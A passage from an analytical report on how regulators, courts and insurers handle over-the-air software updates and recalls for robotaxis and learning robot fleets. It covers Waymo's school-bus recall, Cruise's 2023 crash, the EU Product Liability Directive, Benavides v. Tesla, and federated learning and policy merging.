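Two other proposals from October 2026 would deal with the kind of shared failure that stopped cars in San Francisco and Wuhan. The Commission suggested that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Britain raised the possibility of new requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote help doesn't arrive. On the current timetable, neither proposal will become a rule before 2028.

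### The United States, California and China

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates later if something seems wrong. No federal standard specifies how well a driverless car must drive, and the Alliance notes that NHTSA has no legal power to review and approve a safety case before release. Regulation 156 doesn't apply in the United States either, so Waymo can update its fleet without NHTSA's approval.

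The American government helped write the global template and supported it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is then expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text, or to explain why it can't. So far NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance, with chapters planned on topics including safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks. It is taking comments on the topics until 31 July 2027.

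Consumer Reports worries that an American safety case without independent review would be an "unreviewed self-attestation". The Alliance would accept safety cases as a documentation duty, with audits afterwards, and wants companies to be able to use internal reviewers who are separate from the development team. Internal reviewers know the system well and can start at once, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and being on a separate team doesn't remove that pressure. The Alliance argues more convincingly that no government can yet assess these safety cases in the depth envisaged in the UN texts. If so, formal approval could give the public more confidence than the review justifies.

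NHTSA's best source of routine information is a 2021 standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026 the agency asked to renew the reporting requirement for three years, making it lighter and focusing it more on safety-critical information (NHTSA). Because the order covers crashes, companies need not report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything.

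California fills part of the gap with permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. A company needs further approval to expand the permitted area or drive in new conditions, but it doesn't usually need a new permit for a software update within those limits. The state's main strength is that it can impose narrow restrictions quickly. In November 2026, it took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways after the latest incidents at roadworks, without having to wait for a recall. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, which solves the problem of having no driver to cite.

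China supervises updates more directly. Under rules from 2022, carmakers file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry, and the requirements increase with the effect of the update:

- If it doesn't change safety, environmental performance, energy use or theft protection, the company can release it after filing.
- If it does change one of these, the company also has to show that the car still complies.
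- If it changes the car's approved technical parameters, the company must first amend the approval.
- If it concerns automated driving in which the system does all the driving, even if a person must take over on request, the ministry has to approve it.

China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened supervision in February 2025 and said companies must not use updates to hide defects. An update that repairs a safety defect has to go through the recall process. Companies' filings give the government a list of what changed and when, while NHTSA has to request this information from each company. Filing an update doesn't test it, though, and requiring approval can delay a repair as easily as a risky new feature.

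China has also turned the global template into binding law, with more detail. Its standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs). When a car can't continue, it should aim to stop in a safe area or at the roadside, depending on how severe the failure is. This matters because cars can stop in unsafe places, as they did on Wuhan's elevated roads in March 2026.

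| | Before cars enter service | When the software changes | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN type approval | Authority audits the company and approves the vehicle type | Company judges whether the approval is affected and notifies the authority if so | Authority can require correction or withdraw approval |
| NHTSA | Company certifies its own cars | No advance approval | NHTSA investigates and can require a recall |
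| California | State issues permits | State approves changes to the permitted conditions | State can restrict or suspend permits |
| China | Ministry approves the vehicle type | Company files the update; some updates need approval | Market regulator supervises recalls |

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving round the front of such a bus. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle that hid the lights and stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October.

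The school district in Austin, Texas, had stronger evidence because cameras on its buses record passing vehicles. It documented 19 violations, including one in which a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

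The district wrote in November that five of the violations happened after Waymo told it about a software improvement, and asked the company to keep its cars away while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, and finished sending a further fix to the whole fleet on 17 November 2025.

On 10 December Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered more than 3,000 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, defended the company's overall record with pedestrians but accepted that its cars should behave better around school buses. Waymo had already repaired the cars when it filed the recall, so the filing gave NHTSA no chance to test the fix beforehand. It did put the fault and its remedy on the public record and give NHTSA a formal basis for checking the remedy later.

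In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but can't order recalls, opened its own investigation in Austin. It found that software was only part of the problem. In one case that month, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote attendant about whether the bus had active signals. The attendant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

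Better detection alone might not prevent this. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 stopped school buses a month, requests help with one in 100, and gets a wrong answer to one request in 50. That makes two violations a month, even if the cars make no mistakes on their own. The operator could train its attendants better or have two of them answer each request. It could also program the car to remain stopped whenever its sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the attendant says, although a false detection might then leave the car blocking the road.

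NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to investigate whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, and it will try to establish what caused them. A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in January, concerns a Waymo vehicle that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

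That most incidents came after the fix is serious, but it doesn't prove the fix was useless. Suppose observers recorded 20 violations in the three school months before the fix and 30 in the nine school months after it. Most violations would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had halved. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per car would have fallen by more than half. The later violations do show that the danger remained, and parents in Austin presumably thought a completed repair meant it was gone.

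To tell a partial repair from a failed one, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the fix, and how often they drove past. The bus cameras record only some of the violations. Waymo's recordings are the obvious source for the number of correct stops, but they may also be incomplete, since a car that doesn't recognise a bus may not log that it met one.

### Recalls over floods, roadworks and smoke

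Waymo had two other large recalls in 2026. One was for cars that could drive onto flooded roads, and the other was the June recall of more than 3,800 cars over freeway construction zones. Both hazards came back in November, on flooded streets in San Francisco and at freeway construction zones.

These later incidents may have had different causes from the original ones. A car that recognises deep water can still get stuck if a street floods around it, and roadworks vary so much in layout that a fix for one may not work for another. This is also why the word "remedy" needs care. Replacing a cracked brake hose removes the defect, whereas retraining a car to recognise roadworks makes mistakes less likely across a range of situations that nobody can list in full. A company could install the remedy on every car and still leave much of the risk.

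Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles over a fault involving smoke. Repairs are easy to deliver to such a small fleet but hard to verify. If each car met smoke once every 100 days, a fleet of 3,800 cars would take about 80 days to record the 3,000 encounters without a failure needed to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Zoox's 105 cars would take nearly eight years. A small operator therefore has to rely on simulation and staged tests with artificial smoke, and a regulator has to judge whether those tests are realistic.

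### Cruise in 2023

NHTSA and the school district could at least compare Waymo's account with footage from the buses. After an October 2023 crash in San Francisco, California's regulators depended much more on the company involved, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary Cruise.

A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, apparently without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over after a crash is normally a good idea, but here it made her injuries worse.

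Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said Cruise had shown it footage that ended with the first stop, and that the DMV learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that internet problems had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it. Cruise had chosen to let the video "speak for itself", and the firm found that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

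The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. It later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.

One important strength of the permit system was that California could take the cars off the road without first proving which line of software was at fault. The state had this power from the first day but used it only after three weeks, because a faulty video connection and the company's silence hid the most important fact about the crash. Data recorders, which the UN rules require, would help only if an authority could get the recording promptly and knew which part to ask for.

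### Fast repairs and scarce evidence

Central control lets an operator repair every vehicle quickly in a recall. Owners of ordinary cars have to book a repair, and in a typical American recall about a third of the vehicles never get one. Waymo repaired its whole fleet before it had filed the recall paperwork. If an update really does stop cars passing school buses, releasing it sooner protects children, and the company should not have to wait for procedural reasons. The operator can also use what it learns from one incident in Atlanta to change its cars in Austin, which isn't possible with human drivers.

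But fast installation makes the traditional measure of a recall, the share of cars repaired, almost meaningless. Regulators have long tracked this share because a new airbag usually made a car safer. A robotaxi fleet can have new software installed on 100% of its cars within days, which doesn't show whether they now behave properly.

The operator holds most of the evidence on that question, and outsiders find it hard to run their own tests. NHTSA can buy a Tesla and drive it past a parked school bus, but Waymo doesn't sell its cars, and a passenger can't choose the software version or arrange for a bus to appear. The Austin cameras were valuable because Waymo didn't control them, but they were there to catch human drivers. Most hazards aren't independently recorded in this way, and no city has cameras on every street that floods.

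The Alliance argues that safety cases and incident analyses reveal design choices to competitors, and that opponents could use them in lawsuits. These are good reasons to keep source code and detailed engineering documents confidential, but much weaker reasons to withhold counts. A competitor would learn very little about how to build a robotaxi from the number of school buses a fleet met in October and the number it illegally passed.

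Consumer Reports wants federal reports to include the miles driven by the automated system, whether the car was outside its operating conditions, and whether a remote attendant was involved. Mileage is a good start, but it is too coarse to judge a specific repair, because a fleet could drive millions of miles at night and during the summer holidays without meeting a school bus. To judge the November 2025 fix, NHTSA needs records of encounters with stopped school buses, separated by software version and including the remote attendants' answers. It can demand this information from Waymo now that it has opened a recall query. The information would have been more useful in December 2025, when Waymo filed the recall and a whole year of school journeys was still to come.

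## Responsibility and liability when one company controls the whole chain

A recall can prevent further injuries, but compensation for people already hurt depends on liability law, which determines who pays and what the victim has to prove. An older philosophical question is whether it is fair to hold anyone responsible for something a machine learned to do.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because the user had no reason to expect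 it.

Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. One of his examples is an imagined advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which adjusts its own walk to save battery power. It finds that galloping is more efficient, and one day it gallops into a small child. Sony didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
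2. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use.
3. Neither the maker nor the user can therefore predict or control some of its actions.
4. It is unfair to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

Matthias thinks society won't give up machines that learn, so it will face a growing number of harms for which nobody is responsible. He also thinks mistakes are unavoidable in reinforcement learning.

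The second step describes a robot that learns alone in someone's flat, but not a centrally trained fleet, whose policy changes only on the company's computers. The company chooses the recordings, the reward and the release date. If Sony had trained the dog this way, the gallop would have existed on its servers first, and Sony could have tested it near a child-sized dummy before it reached any living room.

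The third step is harder to dismiss, because nobody can read a learned update and list the behaviours it changes. But a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular accident. Suppose it releases 50 updates a year, each with a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous behaviour. It can't tell which update will be bad, but the chance of at least one is about 40%. The company also decides how long to test each version and how many robots get it first, which is enough control to make it responsible for the risk. Matthias himself allows that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers.

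Matthias's argument works better for blame than for compensation. Suppose a company tests a version for 30,000 episodes without incident and releases it in stages, and a robot still hurts someone in a situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes. It might be unfair to call the engineers careless. But the company can still owe compensation, because it chose to run the fleet, profits from it and can spread the cost over its customers. The law has long made some people pay for harm without requiring proof that they were at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which obscures this difference.

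### Four gaps, and the person nearest the accident

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci reply that "responsibility" covers several different things, so there are four possible gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody is fairly to blame. This is mainly what Matthias described.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people involved can't understand or explain what happened.
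- A *public accountability gap* exists when institutions can't explain their decisions to citizens.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when designers and managers don't recognise or meet their duty to prevent harm in the first place.

Their remedy is *meaningful human control*, which has two conditions. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter, such as a bystander's safety. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

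Central control makes the second condition easy to meet formally, because somebody approved the release. But suppose that person saw the fleet's success rate rise from 90% to 93.3% and never learned that two robots in one shop had fallen to 10%. The company could identify who approved the update but couldn't find anyone who had understood what it would do. It could also compensate every injured customer promptly and still be unable to tell them why the robot moved as it did.

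The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns of the opposite problem, in which the blame falls on someone who had little control. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb blame to protect the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and bore some of the blame, but Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

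Remote attendants are in a similar position. The attendant in Austin made a mistake in telling a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals, but Waymo had decided what the attendant could see and that one answer was enough. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' careless mistakes at work, so an attendant is unlikely to pay the damages and more likely to be dismissed or prosecuted.

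### Duties that grow with access

Product law traditionally assumed that a company lost control of a product once it sold it. Bryant Walker Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, argues that connected products undermine this assumption. By *proximity* he means a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and their use. He argues that a seller's legal obligations may grow with its proximity.

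American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. It supports a duty to warn people after a sale if four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

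A company whose robots upload every episode and download every policy would easily meet the second and third conditions, which a company that sold toasters for cash in 1995 would probably fail.

A duty to *update* products goes further, and courts have repeatedly refused to recognise one. The leading exceptions come from aviation, where manufacturers keep advising customers on maintenance long after the sale. Smith sees two ways the duty could spread. A court could treat an update as a new sale and judge the company by what it knew on that date, or it could decide that continuing control creates a continuing duty.

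Smith also raises the main objection, which is that some updates need expensive research and testing, so a duty to provide them could discourage companies from making products updatable. Companies could similarly be discouraged from monitoring, because counting near misses creates evidence that they knew about a danger. Smith replies that leaving out remote updates might itself be a design defect, and that courts may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

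This objection is weaker for a learning fleet, because the company can't stop collecting recordings without ending the learning. But the company can store every episode without ever counting the near misses, and AgiBot's success-or-failure labels include no such count. Courts should therefore consider what a company could easily have found in its own recordings, as well as what it chose to look for.

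Liability rules meant to hold powerful companies responsible for their robots could also give the companies a reason to keep more control over those robots. Smith suggests that companies worried about old products might lease them instead of selling them, limit where customers use them, and disable them when the lease ends. Crootof (2019) describes such shifts in power between companies and individuals as possible turning points for liability law.

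### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) puts much of this thinking into law. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the law-firm site Product Law Perspective. Victims have to prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

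Each member state must write these rules into its own law by the same date. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. But a victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before the country has adopted it, and might have to claim against the state for the delay instead.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server. A company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company can't avoid the rules by selling rides instead of cars. The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work. If a robot knocks a shopper into a freezer, the Directive covers her broken wrist and glasses but not the shop's freezer. A passenger whose only loss is a flight missed because a robotaxi stalled gets no compensation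 under these rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts have to consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This comes close to directly rejecting Matthias's conclusion, at least for compensation.

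The most important idea for fleets is *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises updates, and also if it merely has the *ability* to supply them. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose this defence while the product is within their control if the defect comes from one of the following:

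- software, including an update;
- a connected digital service that the product needs for one of its functions;
- the lack of an update needed to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification.

Under the Directive's text, manufacturers in these cases can still use the *development risk* defence, which means arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Product Law Perspective reports that they lose this defence too, but the text doesn't support that. The legal test is objective, so a company that ran only 300 episodes would find this argument hard to make if 30,000 would have revealed the fault. It has a better chance with a fault too rare for any practical test to find. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

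The Directive creates no general duty to supply updates, but a company that leaves a known danger uncorrected may have to pay for the resulting injuries. That liability gives it much the same incentive to supply updates as a duty would.

### Getting evidence from the company

Victims rarely know what changed in an update. Once a victim shows that their claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents that the company has to compile for the case, such as a table of near misses for each software version. Courts can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

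Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The first presumption covers a robot that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a defect even after disclosure, the victim has to show only that a defect is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

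These rules reduce the company's advantage from holding all the logs, but they help only people who bring a claim. Someone whose arm is bruised by a robot may never sue, and may never learn that the robot had been updated the week before.

If a company sells a robot in November 2026 and sends it a dangerous update in 2028, the old rules will normally still apply to the robot unless the update is a substantial modification. For machinery, the definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes the manufacturer planned. The victim could argue that the update is itself a software product that went on the market in 2028. That reading is reasonable, since software is a product in its own right, but courts will have to decide whether to accept it.

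### Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, injury claims mostly depend on state law. The issue in a *negligence* claim is whether the company took reasonable care, and in a *design-defect* claim it is whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. Florida courts use two tests for design defects: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

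On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The lawsuit claimed defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two claims before trial (Stempel, 2025). The design claim was mainly that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and that it did too little to make them pay attention, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains.

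McGee's car had disabled Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. An expert for the victims said a longer wait before he could restore it would have prevented the crash. The case illustrates Smith's point about proximity, because the car had recorded a pattern of misuse and its software could have responded more firmly.

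In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the $129 million was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. The victims were bystanders, but in most states a driver with McGee's share of the fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

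Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

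The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the safety features. It also warns that companies will leave out helpful technology if including some of it makes them liable for not including more. The first point is strong, and the jury did give McGee most of the blame. But the second does not fully address a system whose design makes it easy to misuse.

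The Chamber also relies on a Florida law under which courts judge a design by what was known when the company made the product. This rule suits a product that stays the same. If a company builds a robot in 2027 and sends it a dangerous policy in 2030, judging the policy by what was known in 2027 would make little sense. Treating the update as a new sale, as Smith suggests, would solve this.

EU rules would divide the cost differently. If a court found the car defective, the driver's carelessness wouldn't reduce what Tesla owed the bystanders. If the damages were the same, Tesla would owe the full $129 million and could try to recover part of it from the driver. However, the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering.

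The case also shows why it matters who controls the logs. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. An independent researcher had recovered the data. The EU's presumption of a defect would be a suitable penalty for withholding evidence, but a court can apply it only if someone discovers that the evidence exists.

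### Naming the responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some responsibility before an accident happens. Each approved self-driving vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Journeys without a human in charge also need a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The Act protects a person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most offences arising from how the vehicle drives while the system is driving.

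The named company must keep meeting safety requirements, and the government can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Hiding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. This addresses Elish's concern better than an ordinary lawsuit does, because the law identifies the company before anyone looks for a person to blame.

Compensation comes mainly from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer has to investigate this if it wants its money back, and it has far more experience and bargaining power than the pedestrian.

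The British government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The system covers only road vehicles, so nobody has to name a responsible company in advance for a humanoid in a shop. It also works less well if the named company buys its driving model from someone else, because the company may have to answer for behaviour it can't correct on its own.

### One injury under the three arrangements

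Suppose a robot that first went on the market in 2027 restocks shelves in an EU country that has adopted the Directive. On a Monday, a new policy makes the robot move faster by having it swing cartons at head height. A week later, the robot hits a shopper and breaks her cheekbone. Her losses, including compensation for pain, come to €40,000.

| | Single company | Sold product | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
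| Whom she can sue | The company that makes, trains and runs the robot | The manufacturer, and the shop if it was careless | The robot maker and the model supplier, and the shop if it was careless |
| What she must prove | Injury, defect and causal link | The same against the manufacturer; carelessness against the shop | The same against the robot maker; also that the supplier's software made the robot defective |
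| Who holds the logs | The company | The manufacturer has the training and version records; the shop has its own camera footage | The supplier has the training records, the robot maker the delivery records, and the shop its footage |
| What contracts can shift | Some of the cost to parts suppliers | The final cost between manufacturer and shop | The final cost among all three |

No contract between these companies can reduce what a liable manufacturer or supplier owes the shopper under the Directive. The liable company's insurer can pay her and then try to recover the money from another company.

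When one company controls the whole chain, a woman hit by one of its robots has one obvious defendant, and the company can't blame anyone else for the update. Footage of the collision might be enough to show an obvious malfunction. If the company replies that she stepped into the robot's path, she can ask for the near-miss counts before and after the update. A rise from 10 to 40 near misses per 10,000 encounters would be good evidence of a likely defect.

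An injured employee can be worse off when the employer also makes the robot, at least in the United States. Workers' compensation usually pays without proof of fault but prevents the employee from suing the employer. The employee can still sue a separate manufacturer, but will often lose that option if the employer made the robot, as Amazon does for its warehouses.

Suppose that, in the sold-product arrangement, the manufacturer had sent a correction on Thursday and the shop had postponed it. The manufacturer would still owe the shopper the full €40,000, because it supplied the faulty update and another party's failure doesn't reduce its liability. It could then try to recover some of the money from the shop. If the injured person owned the robot and had carelessly ignored the correction, a court could reduce the compensation.

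In the split arrangement, the shopper can recover full compensation from either the robot maker or the model supplier if both are liable. She should probably sue both, because the Directive's disclosure rules apply to the parties in the case, while other companies' duties to disclose depend on national law. The supplier can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the maker's instructions, such as a demand for faster movements.

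A robot maker that has paid the shopper can normally seek reimbursement from the supplier, but if the supplier is a small business, their contract may rule this out. If the model's developers released it free and open-source outside any commercial activity, the Directive makes the robot maker that built it into its product liable instead of the developers.

The hardest case is one in which the shop retrained the policy without the robot maker's permission. The maker would say the change was outside its control. The shop might reply that the change was too small to count as a substantial modification, so the shop hasn't become the robot's manufacturer. The shopper could still argue that the shop developed defective software for its own use or was careless. She has a reasonable chance of winning, but this case is much closer to Matthias's responsibility gap than any case under the single-company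 arrangement.

### The same injury in Florida

In Florida, the shopper could bring a design-defect claim and offer the previous policy as the reasonable alternative design. Victims often need an expert to propose a safer design and show that it would have worked, but here the company had already run one on its whole fleet until the week before. American evidence rules generally prevent victims from using repairs made after an accident to prove a defect, but the previous policy was in use before the accident.

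The company's best reply would be that the new policy was safer overall, perhaps because it removed nine dangerous situations and introduced four. The court would have to decide whether to compare the two policies as a whole or only the way they swing cartons. The company's defence would be weaker if a simple height limit could have prevented the high swing while keeping the nine improvements.

Smith points out that in design-defect cases, American courts often assume the manufacturer knew about the risk, so the jury weighs the risk against the cost of the safer design but not the cost of discovering that it was needed. With a learned policy, discovery can account for nearly all of the cost. Restoring the previous policy might take minutes, while finding the fault might take 30,000 episodes. A jury that considers only the cost of the fix will nearly always think the company should have acted.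 This may be a fair way to decide who pays, but the verdict isn't good evidence that the engineers were careless.

Florida also lets a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. In August 2026, a state appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded (Rabb, 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*). This inference could help a shopper hit by a robot that plainly malfunctioned. It would help less if the robot hit her but then shelved the carton correctly, and the company argued that it had worked normally.

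Strict product liability applies to products and not to pure services, so a person injured by a robot that its maker runs as a service and never sells might have to rely on negligence. Robotaxi companies could make the same argument about driving software they never sell. Smith doubts that companies should base their business on this distinction, since a sale usually happens somewhere in the supply chain. A passenger, unlike a pedestrian, may also have accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration.

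### When one update injures many people

Insurance works best when accidents are independent, so that premiums from many customers pay for the few who make claims. But robots running the same control policy can injure people in many places in the same week. In the earlier example of 3,000 robots, a faulty update caused about 45 harmful events when the operator released it to the whole fleet, and about seven when the operator released it to 10% of the robots first. At €40,000 per event, the harm would cost €1.8 million in the first case and €280,000 in the second.

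Many product-liability policies have a *batch clause*, which treats all claims from one defect as a single loss with a single limit. If the limit were €1 million, the company would have to pay €800,000 itself after the full release. A large company could pay that, but a small one might go bankrupt. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance, and it allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of bankrupt companies.

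Before setting a premium, an insurer has good reason to ask whether the operator releases updates in stages, and it could refuse to cover updates that are not staged. It would need the operator's records of near misses and software versions to judge the risk well. Without them, it would have to charge careful and careless operators much the same.

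## Ways of dividing control over updates

Courts and insurers mostly act after someone gets hurt. Customers, outside assessors and governments can take some control over updates before that happens. Each arrangement has drawbacks, so each should be judged by how much learning the fleet gives up, whether fewer robots fail together, and whether someone clearly remains answerable for what the robots do.

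### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, recordings stay at the site where the robots made them. A central server sends every site the current policy, and each site trains its copy on its own recordings. The site then sends back only the changed weights and the number of samples it trained on. The server averages the results and sends out the average for another round:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\theta_k$$

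Here θ_k is the weights from site *k*, n_k is its number of samples, and N is the total number of samples. As with pooled recordings, large sites can outweigh small ones. Every site also gets the same policy, so a fault in it still reaches the whole fleet.

The main gain from federated training is privacy. *FedVLA* (2025), a paper on using it for robots, points out that recordings from homes often expose sensitive information. Keeping the recordings at home greatly reduces this exposure but doesn't end it, because researchers have reconstructed training images from shared network updates.

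Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, measured how much learning this gives up. In simulation they divided 40 tasks among eight sites. They also had two or three real sites stack coloured cubes with the SO-101, a cheap open-source arm. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Policy | Test | Pooled recordings | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
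| π0.5 | Simulation, 8 sites | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation, 8 sites | 96.8 | 91.0 |
| SmolVLA | Simulation, 8 sites | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| π0.5 | Real arms, 2 sites | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| π0.5 | Real arms, 3 sites | 67.8 | 43.3 |

The simulated results depend on how much robot data the policy had been trained on beforehand. π0.5 had been trained on over 10,000 hours and needed only small changes, so its eight copies stayed similar and averaging them worked well. SmolVLA had been trained on about 100 hours, and its copies diverged.

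People had calibrated the real arms differently at two of the sites, a problem that the simulation lacked. The two sites' recorded wrist positions differed by about 100 degrees on average, although the arms were the same model. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but couldn't grip it steadily or stack it precisely. Better calibration might close much of this gap, but until somebody shows that it does, a company that switches a working fleet to federated learning should expect a worse policy.

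Federated learning also rules out some methods. *Learning from Fleet Experience* improves a policy by comparing one robot's failures with other robots' successes, which a server can't do without the recordings. Accountability also suffers without the recordings, because the company that runs the server still decides what to release but can't check whether a site has labelled near misses as successes.

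### Merging separately trained policies

Federated learning starts every site from the same policy and repeatedly averages the sites' weights. *Policy merging* can combine policies that robots trained separately, sometimes in a single step after training. Plain averaging of these policies' weights usually fails, because two networks can encode the same skill in different weights.

For example, suppose a network has to turn an arm towards a cup. Its first hidden unit (an internal element between the camera input and the movement output) responds when the cup is on the left, and its second responds when the cup is on the right. The first unit's connection to the output has a weight of −1, which turns the arm left, and the second unit's has a weight of +1, which turns it right. A second network does the same job with the two units in the opposite order. In the average of the two networks, both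 units respond equally to either side and both output weights are zero, so the arm never turns. If an engineer first swaps the second network's units, together with their connections, the averaged network turns the arm correctly.

Real networks have far too many possible orders to try them all. A layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, a different team from AgiBot's, therefore developed FLEET-MERGE, which finds a good order in small steps:

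1. Each robot trains its own policy on its own recordings.
2. The server averages these policies to make a reference policy, leaving the units in their original order the first time.
3. A selection of robots each blend their own policy with the reference in random proportions and measure how badly the blend imitates their own recordings. They adjust the order of their units to reduce the error. At this stage a unit can be partly in one position and partly in another, which makes gradual adjustment possible.
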